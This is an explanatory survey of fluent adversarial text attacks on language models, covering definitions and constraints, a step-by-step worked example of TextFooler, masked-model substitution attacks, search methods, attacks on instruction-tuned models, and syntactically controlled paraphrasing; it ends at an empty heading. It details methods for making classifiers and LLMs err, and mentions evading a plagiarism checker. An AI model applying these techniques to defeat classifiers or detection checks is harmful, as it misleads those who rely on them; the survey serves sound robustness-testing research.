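# Fluent adversarial text: testing language models with plausible edits

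## What counts as a plausible adversarial text

An adversarial text is an input that someone has changed so that a language model gets it wrong, although people would still give the same correct answer. Researchers write such texts to test models on tasks with a right answer, such as labelling reviews as positive or negative, judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering questions, translating, and solving school mathematics. Crude edits garble the spelling, while fluent edits keep the text reading like ordinary writing because they only substitute a synonym, rephrase a sentence, reword an instruction, or add an innocuous remark at the end.

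Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give an example of a very small edit in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They had trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to label film reviews, and it labelled the line "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative. Changing "film" to "films" turned the label positive. (Their caption says the label went from positive to negative, but a review that tells people to skip the film is surely negative.) No reader would think differently of the review because of the one added letter.

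Replacing "film" with "films" slightly changes the meaning of a text but not the right answer. Much of the difficulty in defining adversarial text comes from this difference between preserving the meaning and preserving the answer.

### Where the idea came from

The first adversarial examples were images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would change how a network labeled it. They found one for every image they tried, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye. Other networks often mislabeled the same altered images, even when trained on different data, so the errors were not specific to one training run.

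Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called these changes "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" and argued that a classifier should ignore changes too small for the image file to record. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel, which discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range from dark to light.

In text, even the smallest possible edit changes a whole character or word, and anyone who compares the two versions side by side can see it. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) lists one exception, attacks that insert invisible characters, but these leave the wording alone and have nothing to do with fluency. Deciding whether an edit is plausible therefore takes a set of judgements about language rather than a test of whether the edit is too small to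 notice, and people can disagree about every one of those judgements.

### The definition

Morris and colleagues put the definition in two halves. Let $F$ be the target model, the one the attacker wants to mislead, let $x$ be an input that $F$ answers correctly, and let $x_{adv}$ be the edited version. A goal function $G(F, x_{adv})$ is true if the model has gone wrong in the way the attacker wanted. Constraints $C_1, \dots, C_n$ each compare the two texts and are true if the edit has stayed within some limit. The edited text counts as adversarial only if everything holds at once:

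$$G(F, x_{adv}) \;\wedge\; C_1(x, x_{adv}) \;\wedge\; \dots \;\wedge\; C_n(x, x_{adv})$$

The goal can be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). With only two labels, these goals are the same.

A translation example from Roth and colleagues shows why both halves matter. The attacker wants an English-to-German system to produce "22C" when it translates "Save me it's over 100F". Changing 100F to 102F achieves this, and the new sentence looks innocent. But the edit also changes the correct translation, so a constraint on meaning rules it out. Replacing "over" with "above" would have been allowed. The system has still made a bad mistake, but on a different sentence, so the mistake doesn't show whether the system can handle the original sentence in other words.

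### Four kinds of constraint

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complained that most work on defences studied abstract games with no connection to a real attacker. They drew up a taxonomy of attackers' goals, constraints and abilities. Morris and colleagues built on it to sort the constraints for text into four kinds, which they illustrated with four bad edits of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

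Changing "summer's" to "winter's" in "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" breaks the constraint that an edit must preserve meaning. This constraint is meant to keep the correct answer the same, and it usually does. But if the task is to tell modern English from the English of Shakespeare's time, replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning and changes the correct label.

Requiring the same meaning can also exclude texts that leave the correct answer unchanged. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, count two questions as equivalent only if each entails the other. This rules out adding even an irrelevant remark, because the longer text entails the shorter one but not the reverse. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, use a looser test. They ask whether a reader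 who had never seen the original would arrive at the same answer, so irrelevant additions can pass. The looser test is the one that ultimately matters for adversarial text, which is *valid* if people still give it the original correct answer. Sameness of meaning is a convenient proxy for validity because a tester can check it without knowing the task.

"Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" breaks the grammar constraint, but everyone still understands it, so an edit can make a text ungrammatical without changing its meaning. Grammar matters when the text has to look competent, for instance when someone edits a plagiarised paper to get it past a plagiarism checker and then hands it in.

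The third edit, "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?", violates overlap, the limit on how many characters or words may differ from the original. A common measure is edit distance, which counts single-character insertions, deletions and replacements. It suits misspelling attacks but works poorly for fluent text, because replacing four letters turns "summer" into "winter" and changes the meaning, while a faithful paraphrase may share few words with its source. Accordingly, Morris and colleagues list paraphrase attacks as the only family that does not try to stay within this limit.

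The last example is "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" The edit preserves the meaning and grammar, but "gonna" was first recorded in 1806, so a reader may suspect that someone has tampered with the line. Morris and colleagues call this constraint non-suspicion. Testers measure it by the *suspicion rate*, the share of texts that readers judge a computer to have altered. The rate depends heavily on the setting, since a sentence that looks normal in a small child's homework can look very odd in an academic paper. Sometimes the constraint does not apply at all. For example, people who download a pirated PDF know that the uploader has altered the file, and they don't care. Whether readers need to be fooled in general is disputed.

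A *plausible* text is grammatical, fluent, true to the original meaning and not visibly tampered with. It does not need to share much wording with the original. Most published synonym-substitution attacks aim to meet all four criteria, but many of their outputs fail at least one.

### The parts of an attack

Constraints define which edits are permitted, but an attack still has to find one that works. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software library for such tests, breaks every attack into four parts. A transformation generates edited versions of a text, the constraints remove the unacceptable ones, a search method selects which of the rest to pursue, and a goal function determines when the search stops.

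*Searching for a Search Method* (2020) gives the middle of this process a name. The search space of a text is the set of all edited versions that the transformation can reach and the constraints allow. If $T(x)$ is everything the transformation can produce from $x$, then

$$S(x) = \{\, x' \in T(x) : C_i(x, x') \text{ holds for every } i \,\}$$

and an attack is a hunt through $S(x)$ for a text that satisfies the goal. A failed attack therefore proves little. The space may hold no adversarial text, or the search may have missed it.

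TextFooler, one of the best-known attacks, changed "Perfect performance by the actor" to "Spotless performance by the actor" and took a BERT classifier from 99% positive to 100% negative. Its transformation relies on word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words in such a way that words with similar uses lie close together. Closeness usually means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

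$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two word vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In ordinary word vectors, opposites such as "fast" and "slow" also end up close together, so TextFooler uses "counter-fitted" vectors, which researchers have adjusted to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart.

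Other attacks get their candidates from a masked language model, such as BERT, which predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. These candidates fit the sentence but can change its meaning. For example, "good" and "terrible" both fit after "the food was". The attacks therefore rely on constraints to preserve meaning. The usual check uses a sentence encoder, a model that turns a whole sentence into a vector, so that cosine similarity can estimate how close two sentences are in meaning. Some attacks also limit perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model.

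The breakdown in *TextAttack* shows how much the published attacks have in common:

| Attack | Goal | Transformation | Constraints | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | any wrong label | neighbouring word among counter-fitted vectors | word-vector distance, same part of speech, sentence similarity | greedy, most important words first |
| GeneticAttack | any wrong label | the same | share of words changed, perplexity, word-vector distance | genetic algorithm, which breeds and selects candidates |
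| BAE | any wrong label | word predicted by BERT | sentence similarity | greedy, most important words first |
| Morpheus | worst possible translation score | different inflection of the same word | none of these | greedy |

TextFooler reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack, but its lead came from looser constraints rather than a better search. It accepted a replacement word at a cosine similarity of 0.5, where GeneticAttack required 0.75. (For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, so these thresholds admit words up to a distance of 1 and about 0.71.) When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same constraints, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often, though it needed over forty times as many tries. Any comparison of success rates may mislead in the same way unless someone has checked that the constraints match.

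### Access, cost and scores

In a *white-box* test, the attacker can read the target model's weights and gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output. In a *black-box* test, the attacker sees only the outputs. Sharma and colleagues add a "grey-box" setting in between, where the attacker also sees the model's scores for possible outputs. Each input sent to the target model is a *query*, and an attack's effort is usually measured in queries.

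Two scores sum up the result. The *attack success rate* is the share of correctly answered inputs for which the attack finds an edit that makes the model err. *Accuracy under attack* is the accuracy that remains once every successful edit is in place. They are tied together:

$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

In *TextAttack*, a small sentiment classifier of an older type labels 77.30% of its texts correctly. TextFooler lowers its accuracy to 2.23%, a success rate of about 97%, while a misspelling attack lowers it to 59.01%, a success rate of about 24%. The success rate therefore depends on the attack as well as the model.

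When testing models that follow instructions, a tester also has to say whether they edited the prompt or the input text. The *prompt* is the instruction, such as "Label this review as positive or negative", and the *input text* is the review. Authors do not always make this distinction. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), for example, uses "prompt" for a user's entire query.

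### The worst case and the ordinary case

People run these tests for two reasons: to learn how badly a deliberate adversary could make the model fail, and to learn how well the model handles the many ways honest users phrase the same request. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) calls the first kind of robustness adversarial and the second general.

You often cannot tell from an edit whether it came from a worst-case test or a test of ordinary variation. Anyone might write "films" for "film", and some attackers deliberately imitate typing mistakes, such as hitting an adjacent key and writing "axhieve" for "achieve". The tests differ in how the tester picks edits and counts results. Let $c(x')$ be 1 if the model answers $x'$ correctly and 0 if it does not. A worst-case test looks for the minimum of $c$ over the whole search space, so one wrong answer is enough to count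 the input as a failure. A test of ordinary variation averages $c$ over the wordings that people would really use.

Random changes and changes chosen by a search can affect a network's accuracy very differently. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to images of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and the network still got 51% right. It got none right when the changes were far smaller but a search had chosen them to fool that network.

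Something similar holds for current language models. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on ordinary paraphrases that nobody had selected for causing errors. Human annotators checked about 1,250 of the paraphrase pairs and agreed that 92 to 98% asked exactly the same thing. Average accuracy typically moved by no more than five points. GPT-4.1 fell from 94.0% to 89.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But averages hide changes on individual questions, because gains on some offset losses on others. For up to 47% of the questions in a benchmark, a model's answers received different marks depending on the wording.

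Sharma and colleagues looked for the worst case. They gave models a question together with passages containing the evidence, left the passages unchanged, and searched for equivalent wordings of the question that would draw out an answer the passages did not support. Faithfulness to the evidence fell by up to 50% for GPT-5-mini. They describe the result of such a search as a lower bound on faithfulness, and *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* likewise refers to gauging the lower bound of performance. Strictly, the result is an upper bound on worst-case faithfulness, because a better search might find a wording that lowers the figure further.

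Thakur and colleagues take an approach somewhere in between. Their software generates a fixed batch of rewordings for each problem, about twenty on average, without searching for the target model's weak spots. It then reports the worst-case and best-case scores. Microsoft's Phi-4 scores 93.4% on GSM8K as usually reported. Its score drops to 38.2% if a problem counts only when the model gets every wording right, and rises to 99.2% if one correct wording is enough.

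That first drop is less surprising than it looks, because a model with an independent 0.95 chance of getting each of twenty wordings right would get all twenty right only 36% of the time. Real errors are not independent, so this calculation does not fully account for Phi-4's score, but a worst-case figure means little without the number of wordings tested.

It also means little if some of the wordings are invalid, and some may be. Thakur and colleagues had a language model check that each rewording kept the original answer, but no person reviewed its judgments. Their featured example is a problem about the total thickness of four books. Phi-4 solves the original but fails when the software turns it into a series of smaller questions. This kind of rewording broke 48.9% of correct answers across their models, more than any other kind. Phi-4 replied that it had insufficient information. The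 reworded problem is printed with an ellipsis in the middle, and the printed text does not give the thickness of any book. If the full version also omits the measurements, Phi-4 was right and the text is not adversarial.

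## Replacing words until the answer changes

The most common way to write fluent adversarial text is to swap words for synonyms one at a time, checking after each swap whether the model still gets the answer right. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack with steps simple enough to follow by hand. Most later attacks borrow from it or are designed to outperform it.

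### How TextFooler works

TextFooler needs only the model's confidence in each label, not its weights. It starts by finding the words that the answer depends on most. To do this, it deletes each word in turn and measures how far the confidence in the correct label falls. Let $X$ be the text, $Y$ the correct label, $F_Y(X)$ the model's confidence in that label, and $X_{\setminus w}$ the text without the word $w$. If the model still answers $Y$ after the deletion, the word's importance score is

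$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

If the deletion alone flips the answer to some other label $\bar{Y}$, TextFooler adds the rise in confidence in the new label:

$$I_w = \big(F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})\big) + \big(F_{\bar{Y}}(X_{\setminus w}) - F_{\bar{Y}}(X)\big)$$

With only two labels the two brackets are equal, so a flip doubles the score.

TextFooler then sorts the words by score and drops the stop words, common words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to wreck the grammar. It takes the remaining words in order, most important first, and does the following for each:

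1. It collects up to 50 synonyms, the words whose counter-fitted vectors lie closest to the original word's, with a cosine similarity above 0.7.
2. It keeps those with the same part of speech.
3. It puts each one into the text and keeps those for which a sentence encoder rates the new text as similar enough to the old.
4. It sends each surviving version to the target model. If any of them changes the label, TextFooler picks the one most similar to the original text and stops. If none does, it keeps the replacement that lowers the confidence most and moves on to the next word.

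Two details of this recipe are uncertain. Jin and colleagues give the synonym threshold as 0.7, but Morris and colleagues report it as 0.5, which is looser. Jin and colleagues are also inconsistent about the sentence check. Their prose describes comparing each new version with the original text, but their pseudocode compares it with the current version, which may already contain several edits. Under the pseudocode, every edit can pass the check even if the final text differs greatly from the original.

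### One review, worked through

Take the review "The jokes are old but the cast is delightful", and suppose that a classifier gives it 0.90 for positive and 0.10 for negative. All the confidences, similarities and synonym lists in this example are invented. Deleting one word at a time gives these scores:

| Deleted word | Confidence in "positive" | Importance score |
|---|---|---|
| delightful | 0.35 (the label flips) | 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 |
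| but | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| cast | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| jokes | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| old | 0.95 | −0.05 |

The other words are all stop words. So is "but", which means that TextFooler leaves it alone even though it ranks second.

The attack therefore begins with "delightful". Suppose the words with the nearest vectors are "charming", "lovely", "pleasing", "delight" and "scrumptious". The part-of-speech check removes "delight", which is a noun here, and the sentence encoder removes "scrumptious". With the remaining three words, the classifier's scores for positive are 0.88, 0.84 and 0.62. None flips the label, so TextFooler keeps "pleasing", which lowers the score the most.

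TextFooler then tries replacements for "cast". With "pleasing" in place, "ensemble" lowers the confidence to 0.55, "troupe" to 0.44 and "casting" to 0.38. The last two flip the label. "Casting" lowers the confidence more, but TextFooler chooses "troupe" because the sentence encoder rates that version as closer to the original, with a similarity of 0.91 compared with 0.88. The result is "The jokes are old but the troupe is pleasing", which the classifier labels negative.

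Most readers would still call this review positive, but "pleasing" is fainter praise than "delightful". This is a weakness of the greedy rule. When no synonym flips the label, TextFooler picks the one the model scores as least positive, and often that synonym really is less positive. After enough replacements, the correct answer may have changed too.

### What it did to BERT

TextFooler's results are dated, since the strongest model it faced was BERT, but researchers still compare later attacks against them. On short film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5% after TextFooler changed 16.7% of the words, or about three words in a twenty-word review. On IMDB, a set of much longer reviews, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6% with 6.1% of the words changed. On SNLI, where the model must judge whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), accuracy fell from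 89.4% to 4.0%.

Ranking words by importance mainly helps an attack succeed with fewer edits. Jin and colleagues replaced the ranking with a random choice of words and kept the share of changed words the same. BERT's accuracy on the short reviews then fell only to 68.3%. But fixing the share of changed words puts a random order at a disadvantage, because it wastes many of its edits. In *Searching for a Search Method*, the random-order attack could continue until it succeeded or ran out of words. Its success rate against BERT was then within five points of the deletion ranking's in eight of nine settings and about twenty points lower in the ninth. In the longer reviews, it usually had to change more words to succeed.

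The edits are also tailored to the model they were tried on. Jin and colleagues gave two older kinds of network the edited IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT, and the networks still labelled about 85% of them correctly. On SNLI, they labelled between 55% and 58% correctly, so more of the errors carried over.

Some of the successes are not adversarial texts. Jin and colleagues list three kinds of mistake in TextFooler's output. TextFooler can pick a synonym for the wrong sense of a word, as when "One man shows the ransom money" becomes "One man testify the ransom money". It can break the grammar, as in "A man with headphones is motorcycle", where the original had "biking". It can also change the right answer. A premise that mentions a kid in a red hat who is running implies "a kid is running", but not "a girl is running".

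### Letting a masked language model choose the words

"Testify" appeared because synonym lists ignore context. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives another example, "The restaurant service was poor", where a synonym list might suggest replacing "poor" with "broke". A masked language model uses the rest of the sentence, so it is more likely to suggest "terrible". However, opposites usually fit the sentence just as well, so the model may suggest them too.

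*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma et al., 2020) reduces the problem by leaving the original word visible to BERT. If "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" fits the sentence just as well, but if the word stays in place, BERT's predictions for that position tend to be closer to its meaning. This also takes less computation, because a single pass through BERT gives candidates for every position. BERT splits rare words into pieces, so for these the attack combines candidate pieces and ranks the combinations by perplexity.

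Opposites still get through as replacements, so for sentiment tasks Li and colleagues remove them with a synonym dictionary. They mention no such filter for inference tasks, where opposites are just as harmful. For example, "The man is sleeping on a bench" implies "The man is asleep" but contradicts "The man is awake", so a model should change its answer when "awake" replaces "asleep".

BERT-Attack lowered BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 11.4%, slightly below the 13.6% TextFooler reached, and changed fewer of the words (4.4%, compared with TextFooler's 6.1%). On Yelp reviews, the two attacks left BERT with similar accuracies, but BERT-Attack changed 4.1% of the words and TextFooler changed 12.8%. TextFooler was the stronger attack on SNLI hypotheses, which average only eight words.

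BAE hides the word before generating candidates, and it can also insert new words next to existing ones. It uses a sentence encoder to catch changes of meaning and checks the part of speech of replacements. Garg and Ramakrishnan compare it with TextFooler on the review "This film offers many delights and surprises." TextFooler produced "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", which is barely intelligible. When BAE both replaced and inserted words, it produced "This beautiful movie offers many pleasant delights and surprises". BERT labelled that sentence negative although the edit had only added praise, so the error is hard to attribute to a change of meaning.

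Most of BAE's strength against BERT came from insertion. With replacements alone, it was weaker than TextFooler on six of the seven datasets tested. On Yelp reviews, it reduced BERT's accuracy to 31%, while TextFooler reduced it to 27%. Allowing BAE to also insert a word next to each replaced word lowered accuracy to 12%. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that replacements from BERT work poorly against a classifier built on BERT because the two share most of their parameters, but they did not test this.

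CLARE, an attack from 2021, can replace or insert a word, and adds a third operation, merging two neighbouring words into one. It takes the new word from RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) gives comparable figures for the main attacks of the time. On the Yelp reviews, CLARE fooled BERT 79.7% of the time, compared with 77.0% for TextFooler and 71.8% for BERT-Attack. The texts differed far more in fluency. CLARE's had an average perplexity of 83.5, compared with 163.3 for TextFooler's, and a grammar checker found about a fifth as many new errors in CLARE's.

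TextFooler's 77.0% success rate is sixteen points lower than in its original experiments, where it cut BERT's accuracy on Yelp from 97.0% to 6.6%, a success rate of 93%. Results from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even when the attack, the kind of model and the dataset have the same names, as they do here.

### A better search or looser rules

All these attacks face the same difficulty, which is that there are far too many possible edits to try. If a text has $W$ words and each has $T$ possible replacements, the number of edited versions is

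$$(T+1)^W - 1$$

For twenty words with ten replacements each, that comes to almost $7 \times 10^{20}$. Attackers have therefore borrowed several general search methods.

TextFooler ranks the words once and then works down the list. A full greedy search instead tries every replacement for every remaining word at each step and keeps the best one. It can miss an edit that helps little at first but makes a later edit work. Beam search makes this less likely by keeping several of the best partly edited texts at each step, for example eight.

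The genetic attack starts with a population of differently edited texts, usually 60. In each round it picks pairs of texts, favouring those that have lowered the model's confidence most, mixes the words of each pair into a new text, and then changes one more word. Particle-swarm search also keeps a population, but it mixes each text with its own best version so far and with the best version of any text in the population.

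PWWS, another well-known attack, works down a ranked list of words as TextFooler does, but it scores each word by multiplying the effect of blanking it out by the effect of its best available replacement. An important word with no damaging synonym therefore ranks lower.

*Searching for a Search Method* compares these methods under identical constraints, using three different sources of replacement words. WordNet is a dictionary-like database of English, and HowNet describes words by the basic units of meaning they contain. These are the percentages of attacks on BERT that succeeded on Yelp reviews:

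| Search | Counter-fitted vectors | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by deletion, as in TextFooler | 33.7 | 54.3 | 91.9 |
| Ranked as in PWWS | 35.3 | 58.2 | 95.1 |
| Greedy | 39.5 | 63.2 | 93.2 |
| Beam, eight texts kept | 42.7 | 67.3 | 95.6 |
| Genetic | 37.6 | 62.1 | 89.3 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2 | 74.9 | 96.6 |

The source of the replacement words affects the success rate far more than the search method does. In the first column, replacing TextFooler's search with beam search raises the rate by nine points, and particle-swarm search adds another four or five but needs many more queries. Across the first row, the search stays the same while the word source changes, and the rate rises from 33.7% to 91.9%.

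A better search raises the success rate by finding adversarial texts that the rules already allowed, so you learn something new about the model. A wider choice of words raises it by allowing more texts, some of which may no longer have the original correct answer. The 91.9% success rate could mean that BERT is very fragile or that HowNet supplies many bad synonyms, and you can't tell which from the rate alone. The benchmark used only software to measure the quality of its texts.

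By contrast, Liu and colleagues found that TextFooler's success rate on Yelp dropped from 77.0% to 34.0% when a small language model filtered out its unlikely word choices. More than half of its successes had depended on unlikely sentences, so the drop does not show that BERT had become more robust.

A better search can also improve the text. On the Yelp reviews, with counter-fitted vectors, beam search changed 3.2% of the words on average, compared with 6.9% for the deletion ranking and 6.6% for particle swarm, and it raised perplexity the least. Beam search is therefore a sensible default for texts of a sentence or two, while the ranked methods remain practical for long ones. There is little reason to use the genetic attack, which beat beam search in only one of fifteen comparisons and usually needed more queries.

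Liu and colleagues found a larger benefit from beam search when they combined it with CLARE's three operations. Going from one text kept per step to ten raised the success rate on AG News, where the model sorts articles into four topics, by up to 17.6 points. They also changed what the search tries to minimise. Earlier attacks push down the probability of the correct label, but with three or more labels this can be a poor guide, because the model only errs once some other label overtakes the correct one. Their search minimises the gap between the correct label and its closest rival:

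$$\min_{x'} \Big[\, p(y \mid x') - \max_{y' \neq y} p(y' \mid x') \,\Big]$$

This gained them about 16 points on both AG News and MultiNLI, a more varied set of sentence pairs than SNLI. On a task with two labels it makes no difference, because lowering one label's probability raises the other's by the same amount.

### Attackers that learn from the target

TextFooler starts from scratch on every text, so finding a swap that works on one review doesn't help it with the next. An attacker with many texts to edit could do better by learning how the target tends to respond. Roth and colleagues list some early attempts, including a neural network that predicts which words are easiest to attack and a program that learns by trial and reward which synonyms to choose. Other attackers train a substitute model to imitate the target and use it to plan their edits.

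Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, trained a version of BERT to propose replacements that would fool a particular BERT classifier. During training, the attacker replaces tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) at random positions and receives a reward $r$, where

$$r = \alpha \times (\text{fall in confidence}) + (1 - \alpha) \times (\text{similarity of meaning})$$

Training then makes the program more likely to choose replacements that earned high rewards. To attack a new text, the program finds the three most important tokens by deleting each token in turn, as TextFooler does, and tries up to 40 replacements for each of the three.

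The trained attacker reduced BERT's accuracy to 2.0% on SNLI and to between 0.8% and 0.9% on the two parts of MultiNLI. TextFooler reduced it to 4.0% on SNLI and to between 8% and 10% on MultiNLI. Before it had learned anything from the target, the same attacker already reduced accuracy to 5.7% on SNLI and to between 2% and 3% on MultiNLI, so most of the drop in accuracy came from the rest of the method.

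The rules explain much of that damage. For the inference tasks, Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1, so the reward gave no weight to meaning. They also acknowledge that the method doesn't require the text to be grammatical. In their own example, the hypothesis "Bin Ladin's agenda stood out among those people." loses its full stop and gains a letter, ending in "peopleg", and BERT changes its answer from "entailment" to "neutral". This is a real error, since people would still give the original answer, but the misspelled text is not fluent.

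The small share of changed text is also less impressive than it seems. Chen and colleagues report 5.1% for SNLI, compared with TextFooler's 18.5%. But an SNLI hypothesis averages eight words, so changing even one alters about 12% of it. The 5.1% presumably counts the premise too, which the attack did not change.

### Instruction-tuned models

BERT classifiers report a probability for every label, and most of these attacks need those probabilities to measure whether an edit has helped. Many commercial language models return only text, so an attacker gets no sign of progress until the answer changes. Older attacks for this setting therefore change many words at once until the answer is wrong, then undo as many of the changes as possible while keeping the answer wrong.

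In *Confidence Elicitation*, Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) use a simpler method and ask the model how confident it is. They ask for up to 20 guesses at the answer and the model's confidence in each, on a five-step scale from "Lowest" to "Highest". Each guess adds points to its label, with more points for higher confidence, and the label's share of all points is used as its probability. The attack then chooses up to five words at random, tries synonyms from counter-fitted vectors, and keeps each swap that lowers the model's confidence in its answer.

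They tested two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on film reviews, AG News, and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning:

| Task | Llama 3 8B, accuracy before and after | Success rate | Mistral 7B, accuracy before and after | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90.6% → 72.7% | 19.7% | 87.9% → 71.8% | 17.9% |
| AG News | 61.6% → 43.1% | 30.7% | 66.0% → 40.8% | 38.3% |
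| StrategyQA | 60.2% → 32.7% | 45.7% | 59.9% → 36.2% | 39.3% |

The attack worked best where the models were already weakest. On StrategyQA, both models got about 60% right before the attack, and random guessing would get about half. Many of their correct answers must have been close to guesses, which are easy to change.

On film reviews, the attack on Llama had a success rate of about 20%, compared with 87% for TextFooler against BERT. This difference doesn't mean that Llama is four times as robust, because TextFooler used exact probabilities and could change any number of words, while the attack on Llama used the model's stated confidence and could change at most five words. The success rate rose when Formento and colleagues allowed more word changes and more synonyms.

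Fluency is still a problem. In one example, a reviewer calls a film "a refreshingly serious look at young women". The attack changes this to "a blithely serious heed at young women", and Llama's label changes from positive to negative. "Heed" is only loosely a synonym of "look", and "blithely serious" is close to a contradiction. The texts came from 2024 models and a 2025 attack, but the bad synonyms are the same kind that TextFooler produced in 2019.

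Formento and colleagues compared their attack with Self-Fool, in which a large language model proposes the substitutions itself. Self-Fool succeeded on fewer than 4% of the inputs in every test. But it gets no feedback on whether an edit has brought the target model closer to an error, so this result is mostly about attacking without a search. A fairer test of what large language models can do would combine their word choices with a search guided by the target's confidence.

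Some reports of robust models deserve little weight. Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, found that no attack succeeded against RoBERTa or Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model. But they tested RoBERTa with only seven attacks, and if the true success rate were 30%, all seven would still fail about 8% of the time. RoBERTa's accuracy before the attack is also 35% in one of their tables and 20% in another. Their BERT classifier got 48% on a two-way sentiment task, no better than chance, so the results of attacking it are hard to interpret.

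A weak search can make a model look robust even when the sample is large. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked models that rank search results or score other models' answers. A masked language model proposed the word swaps, and a beam search kept 16 texts at a time for up to 512 steps. They searched this extensively because smaller searches made their models seem more robust than they were. By that standard, five randomly chosen words is a very weak test of Llama.

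Word substitution can still flip the answers of larger language models. *CluCERT* (2025) opens with an example in which a minimal synonym swap reverses such a model's sentiment label. But the measured success rates come from small or old models. In 2026, Chen and colleagues still used BERT as their only target for inference. Faghih and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues tested newer models, but they reworded whole questions instead of substituting individual words. None of these word-substitution studies ran a long search, with good synonyms, against a frontier model from 2026, so their success rates do not show how often such a model would fail.

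## Rewriting sentences and adding distracting ones

Swapping synonyms keeps a sentence's structure. A tester can also rewrite the whole sentence, or keep the original text and add a sentence that should not affect the correct answer. The results often read better than TextFooler's, but rewriting a sentence can lose part of its content, and adding one can change the meaning of the question.

### Paraphrasing into a chosen structure

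The simplest way to paraphrase a sentence automatically is back-translation, which translates it into another language and back. This tends to change a few words and keep the grammar. Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, built a system that lets the user choose the new grammar. It takes a sentence and a target parse (a tree that shows how words group into phrases) and generates a paraphrase meant to keep the content and follow that structure.

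The training data came from back-translation. Translating the Czech half of a Czech–English collection into English gave over 50 million pairs of English sentences with similar meanings. A parser then analysed the structure of the second sentence in each pair, and the network learned to produce that sentence from its parse and the first sentence.

Nobody wants to write out a full parse by hand, so the user supplies only a template, the top two levels of the tree. For "She drove home", the template is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. A second network expands the template into a full parse, and the first network fills it with words. These are some outputs for "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes":

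| Requested structure | Output |
|---|---|
| "When" clause first, then subject and verb | when the time comes, you'll be a great thief. |
| Quotation, then subject and verb | "you seem to be a great burglar, when the time comes." you said. |
| Question | can i get a good burglar when the time comes? |
| Noun phrases around a preposition, then a verb phrase | look at the time the thief comes. |

The first output is a decent paraphrase. The question no longer says that "you" are the burglar, and the last sentence has little to do with the original. Some content doesn't fit some structures. Iyyer and colleagues filtered out paraphrases that strayed too far from the original, but crowdworkers still judged that 18.3% of a sample were not paraphrases at all, compared with 17.7% for back-translation. Choosing the structure therefore reduced quality only slightly.

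A test of how often paraphrasing flips an answer used ten templates and counted a sentence as "broken" if the classifier labelled the original correctly but got at least one paraphrase wrong. On SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, the controlled paraphrases broke 41.8% of sentences, while ten back-translations broke 20.2%. On SICK, a set of short sentence pairs for inference, the figures were 33.8% and 20.4%.

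These seem to be shares of all sentences, including those the classifier already got wrong. Its accuracy on SST was about 83%, so the attack success rate would be around half. But, as with Thakur and colleagues' batches of rewordings, the more versions a tester tries, the more likely the model is to fail on at least one.

Some of the flips were also deserved. When crowdworkers labelled a sample of the successful SST paraphrases, they agreed with the original label 77.1% of the time for controlled paraphrases and 68.1% for back-translations. Multiplying these by the shares of broken sentences leaves roughly 32% and 14%, so the controlled paraphrases keep their lead. (This is only an estimate, because a sentence with one invalid paraphrase may also have a valid one that fools the classifier.)

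One paraphrase turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure", and the classifier changed its answer although almost nothing but the word order was different. In another successful attack, the paraphrase dropped the opening words "moody, heartbreaking" from a favourable review. A paraphrase can lose a whole phrase and still read smoothly, which makes the loss harder to spot than the single-word distortions of word substitution.

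### Rules, styles and rewriting on request

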